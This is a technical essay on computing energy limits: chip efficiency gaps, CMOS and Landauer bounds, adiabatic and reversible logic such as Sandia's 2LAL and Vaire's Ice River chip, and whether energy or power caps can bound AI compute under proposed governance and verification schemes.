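
| Hardware | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 210 | 420 | – |
| TPU v7 | 130 | 250 | – |
| Trainium 3 | 310 | 330 | 1,300 |
| Maia 200 | 170 | 170 | 350 |
| Rubin, whole site | 180 | 170 | 340 |

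For 16-bit operations, the gap has shrunk only a little since 2023. For 8-bit operations, it has more than halved, from 420 to about 170. The 4-bit gap is larger than the original paper's 207, although chips have not become less efficient. The rule assumes that halving the number of bits cuts the energy per operation to a quarter, but real chips save less than that when going from 8 to 4 bits.

At an improvement of 40% a year, closing a gap of 170 takes 15 years and closing one of 350 takes 17. The difference between these gaps is smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate. The estimate could be off by a factor of five either way, so the 4-bit gap for Maia could be anywhere from 70 to 1,700.

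Part of the gap exists because chips cost much more than the electricity they use. An H100 sold for about $30,000 in 2023, and running it at full power for five years at American industrial rates costs about $3,000. Buyers therefore want the chip to run fast, even if a lower voltage and a slower clock would use less energy per operation.

### Is CMOS only ten times from its limit?

Frank and Edwards concluded in 2023 that conventional CMOS was only about a factor of ten below its ultimate efficiency. Their estimate was for the energy of a single gate's signal, not of a FLOP. Under the industry's roadmap, that energy halves by 2037, and they thought it could perhaps fall by a further factor of four before thermal noise becomes a problem, for a total reduction of a factor of eight.

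On the roadmap, the energy of a typical signal reaches its minimum of about 200 attojoules, or 48,000 kT, around 2030. That is far above thermal noise, but the signal has to charge wires and several other gates, which by Frank and Edwards's account makes it 30 to 40 times larger than the energy in the transistor channels themselves. A single channel, the strip of silicon that conducts or blocks the current, would be down to about 30 kT by 2028. The chance of thermal motion supplying that much energy is about 1 in 10¹³ per attempt, but it rises to 1 in 22,000 at 10 kT. Designers cannot keep reducing the signal energy without also reducing the channel energy that keeps each transistor reliable.

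A limit on gates does not determine how many of them an operation needs, and architecture supplied half of the gains between 1997 and 2022. Using fewer gates explains only a small part of why one estimate leaves room for a factor of ten and the other for a factor of 200. At the middle of Ho and colleagues' ranges, a 16-bit operation takes 4,800 switches, compared with 14,800 in the H100, so fewer switches contribute a factor of three. The energy per switch, including wiring, falls from 48 attojoules to 0.36, a factor of about 130.

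The two estimates therefore differ in the devices they assume rather than the voltage. The middle of Ho and colleagues' range is 0.245 volts, and Frank and Edwards calculated that conventional CMOS at exactly that voltage would gain a factor of six over the end of the roadmap, or twelve over 2022. Most of the remaining difference is in the wires. Ho and colleagues assume wires that are five times shorter and have a third of the capacitance per metre. The roadmap includes no such improvement in capacitance, and it shrinks the spacing of transistor gates only from 48 nanometres to 38 by 2037.

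Ho and colleagues asked what CMOS might achieve if manufacturers could build almost anything silicon permits, and the roadmap is too cautious for that question. It is the better guide to the chips of the next ten years, and it leaves room for at most about a tenfold energy saving per gate. Further gains would have to come from architecture, numbers with fewer bits, or circuits that do not dissipate ½CV² at every switch. Frank has a professional interest in such circuits, having worked on them for years, but his reading of the roadmap does not depend on it.

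### The comparison with the brain

Frank and Edwards also compared the H100 with a human brain. They assumed that the brain has 100 billion neurons with 10,000 synapses each, fires an average of 0.7 times per second and uses 20 watts. This gives 700 trillion synapse firings per second at 28.6 femtojoules each. They gave a figure of 253 femtojoules per 8-bit operation for the H100. If one synapse firing is equivalent to one such operation, they concluded, the chip was only about eight times less efficient than the brain.

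The speed and power they list for the chip give 177 femtojoules per operation, which does not match their figure. The listed speed also includes the gain from sparsity. Without that gain, an 8-bit operation takes 354 femtojoules, 12 times the figure for a synapse. On Maia 200, an 8-bit operation takes 148 femtojoules, five times the synapse figure, and a 4-bit operation takes 74, less than three times. The 4-bit comparison may be the fairest, because Ho and colleagues note that some estimates put the precision of the brain's operations at about four bits.

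The brain's energy per operation depends on what counts as an operation. Dividing the same 20 watts by the number of neuron firings per second gives 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ joules per firing, which is what von Neumann calculated in 1949 from quite different assumptions. Counting synapse firings instead lowers the figure 10,000-fold. A synapse firing might also do more than one multiplication and addition, or most of the firings might contribute nothing to the result.

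Frank and Edwards estimated that the practical limit for 8-bit arithmetic in CMOS is about the same as the brain's energy per synapse firing, and they asked whether this was a coincidence. Their numbers are not enough to answer that, but they do show that the brain is not close to the Landauer bound, because 28.6 femtojoules is nearly ten million times kT ln 2 at body temperature. To show that evolution has reached a physical minimum, one would have to identify a different limit, such as the energy needed to send a reliable signal along a living fibre, and show that no other arrangement of the same cells could do the job with fewer signals.

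## 1990s–2026: circuits that recover their energy

An ordinary CMOS chip turns ½CV² into heat at every transition because it connects each wire abruptly to a fixed voltage. Adiabatic switching changes the voltage gradually, so most of the energy stored on the wire can flow back into the power supply. Engineers have known since the early 1990s how to build such logic from ordinary transistors. Building a power supply that recovers the energy proved harder, and a 2025 test chip that included one saved about 30% of the energy.

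### What a gradual ramp saves

The heat comes from current flowing through the resistance R of the transistor that connects the wire to the supply. If the transistor switches on suddenly, the full voltage V appears across it. The current starts at V/R and dies away as the wire charges:

I = (V/R) e^(−t/RC).

The heat is the integral of I²R over time, which is (V²/R) × (RC/2), or ½CV². The resistance cancels out because a transistor with lower resistance carries a larger current for a shorter time.

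If the supply rises in N equal steps and the wire settles after each one, each step changes the voltage by V/N and dissipates ½C(V/N)². The N steps together dissipate ½CV²/N, so ten steps produce a tenth of the heat of a single jump.

A smooth ramp has the same effect. If it lasts a time t much longer than RC, it delivers the charge CV at a nearly constant current of CV/t, and the heat is

(CV/t)² × R × t = (RC/t) × CV².

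Frank, Brocato and colleagues (2020), in *Reversible Computing with Fast, Fully Static, Fully Adiabatic CMOS*, give this formula with an extra factor for ramps that are not quite straight. It overstates the heat of short ramps. The exact result for a straight ramp is (RC/t)CV² × [1 − (RC/t)(1 − e^(−t/RC))], which gives these values:

| Length of ramp | Heat per transition | Compared with an abrupt switch |
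|---|---|---|
| Abrupt | 0.50 CV² | 100% |
| RC | 0.37 CV² | 74% |
| 2RC | 0.28 CV² | 57% |
| 10RC | 0.090 CV² | 18% |
| 100RC | 0.0099 CV² | 2% |

Discharging works the same way. The supply ramps back down, and the charge returns to it with a similar loss.

The ramp takes up a fixed share of each clock cycle, so the energy dissipated per operation falls in proportion to the clock speed. Power is energy per operation times operations per second, so it falls with the square of the speed. Hannah Earley, who co-founded the reversible-computing company Vaire, told FirstPrinciples that running a clock at half speed reduces "your energy by a factor of four". The factor of four is correct for each chip's power, but the energy per operation only halves.

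### Leakage sets a best speed

Slowing down does not save energy indefinitely, because a slower operation leaves more time for leakage. If ℓ is the leakage power and a is a constant for the ramp losses, the energy per operation at clock speed f is

E = af + ℓ/f.

The slope of this curve, a − ℓ/f², is zero at f = √(ℓ/a), where the energy reaches its minimum of 2√(aℓ). The two terms are equal at that speed, so leakage accounts for half the power. Frank and Edwards used this condition to define the point of greatest efficiency when they modelled adiabatic chips.

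Take a wire with a capacitance of 10 femtofarads, a transistor with a resistance of 10,000 ohms and a supply of 1.8 volts. RC is then a tenth of a nanosecond. Assume that each clock cycle contains one rising and one falling ramp, each lasting an eighth of the cycle, and that leakage is one picowatt (10⁻¹² watts).

| Cycles per second | Ramp losses per cycle | Leakage per cycle | Total per cycle | Power |
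|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 5,200 aJ | 0.01 aJ | 5,200 aJ | 520,000 pW |
| 10 million | 520 aJ | 0.1 aJ | 520 aJ | 5,200 pW |
| 1 million | 52 aJ | 1 aJ | 53 aJ | 53 pW |
| 139,000 | 7.2 aJ | 7.2 aJ | 14.4 aJ | 2 pW |
| 10,000 | 0.5 aJ | 100 aJ | 100 aJ | 1 pW |

Abrupt switching would dissipate 32,400 attojoules (aJ) per cycle. Adiabatic switching at its best speed reduces this by a factor of 2,250, but the circuit runs about ten thousand times slower than a modern processor.

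Speed matters little near the optimum. Running twice or half as fast takes only 25% more energy than the minimum. Reducing the minimum is harder because it is proportional to the square root of the leakage. Halving it requires cutting leakage to a quarter, which also halves the optimal speed.

Designers can reduce leakage by raising the voltage at which a transistor turns on, but the supply voltage has to be at least about twice that threshold, and a higher supply voltage increases the ramp losses. Thicker insulation under the gate reduces a different leakage current, which tunnels through the insulation. The minimum therefore depends on how the device is made, unlike kT ln 2.

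Even without leakage, a computer running at a finite speed dissipates some energy. In 2022 Earley, then at Cambridge, published what Quanta Magazine (2025) calls a rigorous account of how efficient reversible computers could be. She found that they emit much less heat than conventional computers, but still some.

### Why the logic has to be reversible

A circuit keeps these savings only if it never changes a voltage abruptly. To prevent abrupt changes, Frank and colleagues say a transistor must not switch on while there is a voltage across it (a "spark") or switch off while it is the only path for a current (a "squelch"). Designers must also keep diodes out of the charging path, because a diode's built-in voltage drop wastes energy at any speed.

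Turning on a transistor across a voltage difference ΔV dissipates ½C(ΔV)². In the example circuit, even a difference of a tenth of the supply voltage produces 162 attojoules of heat, 11 times the minimum for a whole cycle. Such differences build up on floating wires, which are disconnected from every supply for part of the cycle, so leakage or neighbouring wires can shift their voltage.

These rules also force the logic to be reversible. As in Orlov's capacitor experiment, a circuit can discharge a wire gradually only if it has a copy of the wire's bit or can recompute it. Otherwise it must connect the wire to ground whatever the wire's voltage. With random data, half the wires are at full voltage, and each of these dissipates ½CV² when grounded.

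In the example, such a reset dissipates an average of 8.1 femtojoules, which is 2.8 million times the Landauer bound of kT ln 2. An irreversible step in an adiabatic circuit therefore dissipates far more energy than the bound requires. One such reset every thousand cycles would raise the minimum energy in the table by more than half. To avoid such resets, the circuit has to uncompute its intermediate results, which takes extra time and memory.

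One way to do so, known as Bennett clocking, keeps the ordinary gates. The stages of a circuit power up one after another and then power down in reverse order. Each gate's inputs stay in place until its output has returned to neutral, so even an AND gate loses no information. However, the circuit cannot take in new data until it has powered down. Hänninen, Snider and Lent (2014) calculated that the scheme could reduce switching energy about tenfold. They used a deliberately pessimistic model of 32-nanometre transistors and did not build a chip.

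### A power supply that takes the energy back

An adiabatic circuit returns its energy to the supply, but the benefit is lost if the supply turns that energy into heat. The usual solution is a resonator, in which the circuit's capacitance exchanges energy with an inductor, a coil that stores energy in a magnetic field. Earley compares the resonator to a swinging pendulum (*IEEE Spectrum*, quoted in Boing Boing, 2025). As with the pendulum described earlier, only the energy lost in each cycle needs replacing.

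Engineers rate a resonator by its quality factor Q, which is 2π times the energy it stores divided by the energy it loses per cycle. Frank's team at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, obtained a Q of about 3,000 in simulations with a simple model load. A resonator with that Q loses about 0.2% of its energy per cycle, so even perfect logic connected to it could reduce energy use by at most a factor of about 480. Sandia's *Stretching the thermodynamic limits of HPC efficiency* describes the resonator as designed to recover more than 99.9% of the signal energy, which by this definition would require a Q above 6,000.

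The shape of the wave also matters, because transistors need flat stretches in which to switch without sparks or squelches, and the sine wave from a simple resonator never stays level. The ideal wave is a trapezoid, with straight ramps between flat tops and bottoms. The Sandia design approximates it by using transformers to add sine waves at one, three, five, seven, nine and eleven times the clock frequency, each from its own tuned circuit.

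### MIT and Sandia

Fredkin and Toffoli proposed electronic circuits of this general kind to the US defence research agency DARPA in 1978. Several groups published partial designs over the next fourteen years. In 1993 Saed Younis and Tom Knight of MIT described charge recovery logic, the first fully adiabatic CMOS design for general sequential computing, but it left some wires floating. In 1994 Younis described a version meant to avoid this, but each clock cycle took 24 ramps, and some transistors still turned themselves off partway through a ramp.

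Michael Frank worked on reversible test systems at MIT in the same decade. Conventional chips were improving exponentially, so industry had little reason to adopt an alternative. According to Quanta Magazine, Frank gave up the work and left the field for a time to open an internet café. He later formed a research group at Sandia as conventional chips approached their limits.

The group worked on a design called 2LAL, for two-level adiabatic logic, and in 2020 published a static version, S2LAL, in which no wire ever floats. S2LAL divides the clock cycle into eight ticks, each long enough for one ramp. Every signal has a forward gate, which computes it, and a reverse gate, which later clears it. Counting from the tick in which a signal first appears, its cycle runs as follows:

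- **Tick 0.** The forward gate ramps the signal up.
- **Tick 1.** The next stage uses the signal to compute its own output.
- **Tick 2.** The reverse gate reconstructs the signal from that output.
- **Tick 3.** The wire switches from the forward gate to the reverse gate. Both are at the same voltage, so there is no spark.
- **Tick 5.** The previous stage's signal ramps down. Its reverse gate needed the present signal until then.
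- **Tick 6.** The reverse gate ramps the signal down, and its energy flows back to the supply.
- **Tick 7.** The wire switches back to the forward gate, ready for the next bit.

In tick 4, the forward gate's supply ramps down and the signal does not change. A result advances one stage every tick, but each stage accepts a new bit only every eight ticks. Frank and colleagues conjecture that no fully static, fully adiabatic design can be faster.

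The design needs a lot of hardware. An AND gate takes 14 transistors, compared with six in ordinary CMOS, and each bit travels on four wires. Even passing one bit to the next stage takes 40 transistors, counting the forward and reverse gates for both possible values.

The 2020 paper gave only a design, but Sandia later simulated 2LAL and S2LAL in its own manufacturing processes. In a 350-nanometre process, a conventional circuit would dissipate more than 10 femtojoules per device per cycle, while 2LAL dissipated as little as 2 attojoules, about 5,000 times less. Sandia estimates that the saving would still exceed 99% after allowing for the more complicated circuits. Two attojoules is about 700 times kT ln 2.

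In August 2020 the group sent a 2LAL chip for manufacture. It contained a 720-stage shift register, a circuit that only passes bits along. In a later summary, Sandia described the chip as still under test. The 5,000-fold gain therefore comes from simulation and excludes losses in a real power supply.

Frank and Edwards also modelled how many times per second the gates on the industry's roadmap chips could switch within a given power limit if they used adiabatic switching. If the available power falls a hundredfold, a conventional chip has to switch a hundred times less often, because each switch takes the same energy. An adiabatic chip has to slow down only tenfold, because its power is proportional to the square of its speed. The advantage of adiabatic switching therefore grows as the power limit tightens, until leakage becomes the main loss.

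At standard voltages, the advantage peaked at 21-fold. It reached 104-fold when each technology ran at its own best voltage, and about 400-fold when both ran at 0.245 volts, the best voltage for the adiabatic chip. The largest gains apply to chips that dissipate very little power. At 0.01 watts per chip, for example, the clock would be slow and the same work would require many more chips. The model also counts raw switching events, so a reversible circuit that needs extra events to do the same job would gain less.

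### Adiabatic logic at 4.2 kelvin

Superconducting circuits carry direct current without resistance, so they avoid much of the ramp loss. In one well-developed design, the adiabatic quantum flux parametron, the direction of current in a small loop represents the bit. Gradually raising a control current splits a single energy valley into two, and a weak input current determines which one the loop settles into. Lowering the control current merges the valleys again and returns most of the energy.

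These superconducting circuits usually run in liquid helium at 4.2 kelvin. Even an ideal refrigerator uses 70 joules to remove each joule of heat at that temperature, so a gate must dissipate less than 1/71 as much energy as a room-temperature gate to save any energy overall. Real refrigerators typically use several hundred joules or more, so the gate must dissipate proportionally less.

Sandia is also studying superconducting circuits in which the moving objects are fluxons, whirls of current that each carry one quantum of magnetic flux. Fluxons travel freely and interact elastically, like the balls in Fredkin and Toffoli's machine, but they do not have to arrive at the same moment. The group has had a memory cell of this kind made in niobium. Sandia says the work is at a very early stage.

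Cooling ordinary transistors to 4 kelvin also helps, because it exponentially reduces the leakage through those that are switched off. Frank and colleagues add that the resonator can stay outside the refrigerator, with only its supply lines running in, so an inefficient resonator would not heat the cold circuit. This helps equipment that has to be cold anyway, but not a data centre, which would still pay for the energy lost in the resonator.

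### Vaire's Ice River chip

Earley and the entrepreneur Rodolfo Rosini founded Vaire, a London company, in 2021. It combined reversible logic and a resonator on one chip. Frank, who left Sandia to join Vaire, told Science News in *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* that no earlier physical chip had both, and that neither alone can reuse a meaningful amount of energy.

The chip, Ice River, uses a 22-nanometre CMOS process, several generations older than those used for the best processors. In *Vaire tips 'reversible computing' circuit that recycles 50% of energy*, Earley told Clarke that the team had concentrated on the resonator and deliberately kept the logic simple and unoptimised. The logic consisted of shift registers and adders. Ice River did not test multiplication or moving numbers in and out of memory, both of which an AI chip has to do.

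Vaire reports its results as an energy recovery factor. Vaire's *The Technology of Near-Zero Energy Computing* defines this as the energy of the logic signals divided by the energy dissipated per cycle. A conventional circuit dissipates all its signal energy, so its factor is 1. A circuit with a factor of R recovers a fraction 1 − 1/R of its signal energy.

| Circuit | Recovery factor | Recovered | Dissipated |
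|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 1 | 0% | 100% |
| Ice River, adder | 1.41 | 29% | 71% |
| Ice River, capacitor array | 1.77 | 44% | 56% |
| Prediction from simulation | 2 | 50% | 50% |

The measured factors come from Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*, which summarises an *EE Times* report and gives the chip's data rate as 500 million cycles per second. Its figure for the adder agrees with Science News, which reports a saving of around 30%. The capacitor array does no computation, so the adder better indicates how much energy a working circuit might save.

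Quantum Zeitgeist misinterprets the figures. It describes the array as reclaiming 1.77 times the energy that a conventional circuit would dissipate, and one heading calls this a "177 fold" recovery. A circuit that returned more energy than it received would generate power, but Ice River consumed energy in every cycle. A factor above 1 means only that it dissipated less than its full signal energy. The article also claims that the chip beat the predicted factor of 2, which contradicts its own numbers.

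How much energy the chip saved depends on what it is compared with. Science News compares it with a regular chip doing the same computation, while Vaire defines the recovery factor relative to the signal energy of the chip's own circuit. A reversible adder usually has more transistors and wires than a conventional one. If Ice River's adder had 1.41 times the signal energy of a good conventional adder, it would save nothing overall. Earley told Clarke that a second chip would focus on the logic and aim for competitive performance, power and area, which suggests that the first did not.

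The recovery factor also combines losses from the ramps, leakage and the resonator, so it can't be used to work out how much energy a slower clock would save. Vaire instead wants to raise the clock speed to a billion cycles per second. Ramp losses double when the clock speed doubles, so a faster chip would recover more energy only if other losses fell by more. This is possible because the small coils that fit on a chip often work better at higher frequencies.

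No independent laboratory appears to have confirmed the results. In May 2025, Kahn (2025) reported in *Fortune* that Vaire expected to halve the electricity needed for many computations, and noted that nobody had yet verified this independently. In September, a few weeks after the August test described in Science News, Vaire presented results from the chip at the AI Infra Summit session *Introduction to Near-Zero Energy Computing* (2025). Science News quotes outside engineers but reports no measurements by them. One of them, Erik DeBenedictis of Zettaflops, a former Sandia colleague of Frank's, said that Vaire was "much closer" to a useful reversible chip than anyone before. Aatmesh Shrivastava of Northeastern University found the result exciting but expected the technology to take a long time to become mainstream, partly because adiabatic circuits are slow.

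The articles that Vaire lists on its website for 2026 are press coverage, including news of Earley's selection for *MIT Technology Review*'s list of innovators under 35. None reports measurements from a second chip. The company has hired Steve Pawlowski, who used to lead a reversible computing team at Intel Labs. In September, t3n's *Chips mit recycelter Energie* (2026) called the component promising but said more demonstrators were needed.

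Vaire's long-term goal, according to eeNews Europe's *Vaire co-founders discuss adiabatic reversible computing*, is an AI processor nearly 4,000 times as energy-efficient as existing silicon. If all of that gain came from recovering energy, the chip could lose only 0.025% of its signal energy per cycle, compared with 71% in Ice River's adder. The resonator that Sandia simulated would lose about eight times the 0.025% limit, not counting losses in the logic.

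## Whether an energy cap bounds what an AI system can compute

Cryptographers argued in the 1990s over whether a limited supply of energy limits computing. In *Applied Cryptography* (1996), Bruce Schneier used thermodynamics to argue that nobody could find a 256-bit encryption key by trying every possibility, because no energy supply would be large enough. Critics soon pointed out that a reversible computer might not need that much energy.

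### Schneier's argument about long keys

A 256-bit key has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, or about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷. In *The Doghouse*, Schneier (2009) reprinted his calculation of the energy needed just to count that high. He assumed that setting or clearing a bit takes at least kT and that the computer runs at 3.2 kelvin, his figure for the temperature of deep space, so each bit change takes at least 4.4 × 10⁻²³ joules. The Sun puts out about 1.2 × 10³⁴ joules a year, enough for 2.7 × 10⁵⁶ changes, which would run a 187-bit counter through all its values. A typical supernova releases about 10⁴⁴ joules, not counting its neutrinos, and could do the same for a 219-bit counter. Each further bit doubles the energy, so a 256-bit counter would need about 50 billion supernovas.

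In April 1996 a reader of the book asked the cypherpunks mailing list whether theory offered any way around this. One reply, *Re* (1996), named reversible computing. In *septillion operations per second*, a message to another list, Goldberg (2001) wrote that Schneier's explanation "isn't correct" for the same reason. In 2009 Schneier told readers of his blog that he would be happy for someone to update the physics, and one brought up Toffoli and Fredkin gates.

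The critics were right about the physics. Schneier's minimum of kT per change is the assumption von Neumann made in 1949. Counting loses no information, because subtracting 1 undoes adding 1. A key search can be reversible too. The machine decrypts a message with one key, records whether the result makes sense, uncomputes the test and moves on to the next key. At the end it holds only the key it found. Erasing that 256-bit key takes at least 7 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules at 300 kelvin, however many keys the machine tried.

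Long keys are still safe from this kind of search because it would take too much time and hardware, not because it requires a minimum amount of energy. A trillion processors, each testing a trillion keys per second, would need about 4 × 10⁴⁵ years.

### How proposals for AI use energy

Recent proposals for controlling AI mostly use electricity consumption to find computers or check what they are doing. They set limits in FLOPs, FLOPs per second or numbers of chips. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements and found power monitoring in five. Four of the eight give numerical thresholds, none of them in joules or watts. The strictest bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOPs, and the two loosest ban those above 10²⁷.

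Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, come closest to treating energy as a measure of computing. They suggest measuring the energy that reaches a data centre, using grid data or dedicated meters, and converting it into an approximate number of FLOPs. They describe the relationship between energy and FLOPs as direct, but expect the method to catch only large violations. An operator could also hide the energy use, for example by putting the data centre inside a power plant.

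Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted the agreement with the 10²⁴ threshold in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The agreement would also require approval and monitoring for training runs above 10²² FLOPs. Power monitoring would help the parties find chips, but the agreement restricts the chips directly. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s together outside a monitored facility. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains why chips are a better target than large data centres. It cites a 2024 estimate that more than 80% of data-centre power went to non-AI work, so inspectors who looked for high power use would spend most of their time at the wrong sites.

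Power readings can also show what kind of work a chip is doing, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) includes this among its methods. Gargiulo and Kulp tested the idea on a single NVIDIA H200 in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026). They recorded the chip's power ten million times a second in 930 five-second traces, and could distinguish training, inference (running a trained model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models the harder problem of detecting training from a whole site's power draw. In *Information is Power* (2026), ARI asks Congress to make US data centres report their electricity use, with separate figures for training and inference.

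Identifying a type of work from power readings is easier than counting its operations. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) studied whether a perfect power meter could reveal undeclared computing, and concluded that power readings alone constrain it only weakly. The operator controls the number format, the voltage and the data, all of which change the energy per operation. An operator could therefore do the declared work with less energy than the inspector expects and use the energy saved for other work.

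Their model still assumes that the energy per operation does not depend on how fast the operations run. This is reasonably accurate for an ordinary chip at a fixed voltage, since each transition dissipates ½CV² at any clock speed. It is false for adiabatic circuits, so an energy cap that relied on it would weaken if such circuits became practical.

### One gigawatt for a year

A site that draws one gigawatt for a year uses about 3.2 × 10¹⁶ joules. The middle column of the next table shows how many operations this energy could power. The last column shows how much energy it would take to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold for reporting a training run under a 2023 US executive order that has since been revoked.

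| Machine or limit | Operations from 1 gigawatt for a year | Energy for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Rubin site (2026), 16-bit | 5 × 10²⁸ | 17 million kWh |
| NVIDIA Rubin site (2026), 4-bit | 4.4 × 10²⁹ | 2 million kWh |
| Estimated CMOS limit, 16-bit | 9 × 10³⁰ | 96,000 kWh |
| Estimated CMOS limit, 4-bit | 1.5 × 10³² | 5,900 kWh |
| Landauer bound, ten erased bits per operation | 1.1 × 10³⁶ | 0.8 kWh |
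| Landauer bound, one erased bit per operation | 1.1 × 10³⁷ | 0.08 kWh |
| Reversible operations, unlimited time and devices | no limit | no minimum |

The Rubin rows use the maker's peak speeds, so real programs would run more slowly. A one-gigawatt site could in principle finish 10²⁶ 16-bit operations in about 17 hours. The CMOS rows use estimates by Ho and colleagues.

The Landauer bound does not help a regulator keep a system below 10²⁶ FLOPs. If each FLOP erases ten bits, the bound alone rules out 10²⁶ FLOPs only when the energy cap is below 0.8 kilowatt-hours, which a single H100 uses in a little over an hour. In that time the chip completes about 4 × 10¹⁸ 16-bit operations, 25 million times fewer than the regulator's limit. Assuming more erasure per FLOP changes little. If every AND in a schoolbook 16-bit multiplication erased 1.19 bits, the cap would rise only to about 12 kilowatt-hours.

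A usable energy cap therefore has to be based on the efficiency of real chips, which keeps changing. A limit of 17 million kilowatt-hours allows 10²⁶ 16-bit operations on the 2026 site, but almost nine times as many 4-bit operations. If efficiency keeps improving by 40% a year, the same limit will allow 29 times as many operations after ten years. To hold the number of operations constant, the regulator would have to cut the limit by 29% every year.

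### More devices running more slowly

For an adiabatic machine, the number of devices matters as well as their efficiency. Suppose each device dissipates an energy af per operation when it performs f operations per second, where a is a constant of the technology. This is the ramp loss of an adiabatic circuit with negligible leakage. A machine with N devices performs R = Nf operations per second and draws a power of

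P = N × f × af = aNf² = aR²/N.

Solving for R gives

R = √(NP/a).

With a conventional chip, doubling the power doubles the rate, and extra devices are useless once the existing ones consume all the available power. Here the rate depends equally on power and on devices. A hundred times as many devices, each running at a tenth of the speed, do ten times the work for the same power:

| Devices | Speed of each | Energy per operation | Power | Operations per second |
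|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1/10 | 1/10 | 1 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 1/100 | 1/100 | 1 | 100 |

If the cap is on total energy E instead, the machine can also save energy by taking longer. Over a time t, its average power is E/t, and the total number of operations is

W = Rt = √(ENt/a).

The machine's device-time is Nt, the number of devices multiplied by the running time. Under a power cap, unlike an energy cap, a machine that cannot add devices gains nothing by running slower. It should run as fast as the power allows, and its total computation then grows in proportion to time.

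For the example circuit described earlier, a is about 5.2 × 10⁻²³ joule-seconds, and abrupt switching dissipates 32,400 attojoules per cycle. With one gigawatt, abrupt switching allows 3.1 × 10²² cycles per second in total. Adiabatic switching with 10¹⁷ devices, about as many as the transistors in 1.25 million H100s, allows 1.4 × 10²⁴ cycles per second, or 45 times as many, though each device runs at only 14 million cycles per second. Using a hundred times as many devices would raise the advantage to 450 times.

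The law holds only if many slow devices can replace a few fast ones, which requires work that can be split into parts that run at the same time. Training an AI model involves a long series of updates, each starting from the result of the last. A million updates of ten seconds each take 116 days. At a hundredth of the speed, they take 32 years unless the extra devices can split the work within each update.

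### Earley's scaling laws

The square-root law also determines how computing speed grows with the size of a machine. *Engines of Parsimony* (Earley, 2020) considers a computer that takes in power and gives off heat through its surface. If each square metre can carry only a limited amount of power, the total power grows with the surface area A. The speed of an irreversible machine is proportional to its power, so it also grows with A. Most of the interior of a large irreversible machine has to sit idle or serve as storage.

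In a reversible machine, the number of devices grows with the volume V and the power grows with the surface area A, so the square-root law gives a speed proportional to √(AV). A sphere ten times as wide has 100 times the surface area and 1,000 times the volume. An irreversible machine filling the larger sphere can run 100 times as fast, and a reversible one about 316 times as fast, each compared with a machine of the same kind filling the smaller sphere.

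Earley derived the constant for a machine in which molecules compute by random thermal motion, like Bennett's enzyme. Let λ be the number of steps per second in each unit of volume, counting both forward and backward steps. Let b be the fraction by which forward steps exceed backward ones. The machine makes net progress at a rate of bλV, and each net step dissipates about 2bkT when b is small. The power is therefore 2b²λkTV, and eliminating b gives

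R = √(λVP/2kT).

When b is 0.001, each net step forward dissipates 0.002 kT, about 1/350 of the Landauer bound, but the molecules take a thousand steps, forward and backward, to advance by one.

A machine that dissipated nothing could use its whole volume at full speed. Earley argues that no computer can keep this up, because its surroundings always disturb it. She cites Bennett's calculation for a computer made of colliding balls, which answers the question Fredkin and Toffoli had left open. Even if the balls and the apparatus were perfect, tidal forces from turbulence in the atmospheres of nearby stars would randomise the motion within a few hundred collisions. The machine would have to correct its errors, which requires discarding information.

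A quantum computer can reduce this cost by checking for errors very often. Over short intervals, the chance of an error grows with the square of the time since the last check. Checking ten times as often makes an error in each interval 100 times less likely, so the total number of errors falls tenfold. But each check is itself a change of state, and the Margolus–Levitin bound limits how many of those a given amount of energy allows. Earley's result has the form

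R ≤ constant × √(P/kT × E/h),

where P is the power dissipated, E is the energy held in the part of the machine that does the checking, and the constant depends on the design. Both senses of "energy" appear in this formula. With one gigawatt at 300 kelvin and one joule held, the square root is about 2 × 10³¹ per second, compared with 3.5 × 10²⁹ Landauer erasures per second for the same power. The formula counts changes to an orthogonal state, so Jordan's objection applies to it as well.

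In her third paper, on shared resources, Earley found a constraint that the square-root law leaves out. Small processors need to borrow memory from a common pool, and taking or returning a piece of memory changes the pool's entropy. When b is small, each step provides too little energy to drive that change, except over a narrow range of conditions. Earley designed a scheme in which a processor saves up energy until it has enough. The scheme works for any such exchange, but slows the exchange by a factor proportional to 1/b. She had already found a similar delay when processors synchronise with one another.

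This delay could matter a lot for AI because its chips exchange results constantly. If a machine did nothing but such exchanges, and kept dissipating at its usual rate while it waited, its useful rate and its power would both fall as b². Running the machine more slowly would then no longer reduce the energy per exchange. Slow reversible machines therefore gain most on jobs whose parts seldom communicate.

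### What brings a limit back

Under the square-root law, the energy per operation can keep falling without limit. But real machines have energy overheads that grow with the number of devices or the length of the job, and some of these set a minimum energy per operation.

Leakage, the clearest example, sets a minimum energy per operation of 2√(aℓ), where ℓ is the power each device leaks. An energy cap E therefore again limits the total number of operations, to E/(2√(aℓ)). To run at the example circuit's minimum of 14.4 attojoules per cycle, a one-gigawatt machine would need 5 × 10²⁰ devices, as many as the transistors in six billion H100s. At the H100's 2023 price per transistor, they would cost about $190 trillion. An H100 dissipates about 48 attojoules per switch, so the machine would be only 3.3 times as efficient, before accounting for the extra steps of reversible logic. A circuit with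 lower voltages and smaller wires would do better.

If the cap includes the energy used to make a device, that energy has the same effect as leakage. Manufacturing energy m, spread over a working life t, adds m/t to the device's power consumption, whether or not the device is computing. Suppose that making a chip of 80 billion transistors takes 300 kilowatt-hours. Over ten years, this adds about 43 picowatts per transistor, far more than the one picowatt of leakage in the example. The minimum energy per cycle rises from 14 attojoules to 95, and the greatest saving over abrupt switching falls from 2,250-fold to 340-fold. A longer working life reduces this added power, so manufacturing energy would matter less for a machine that lasted for centuries.

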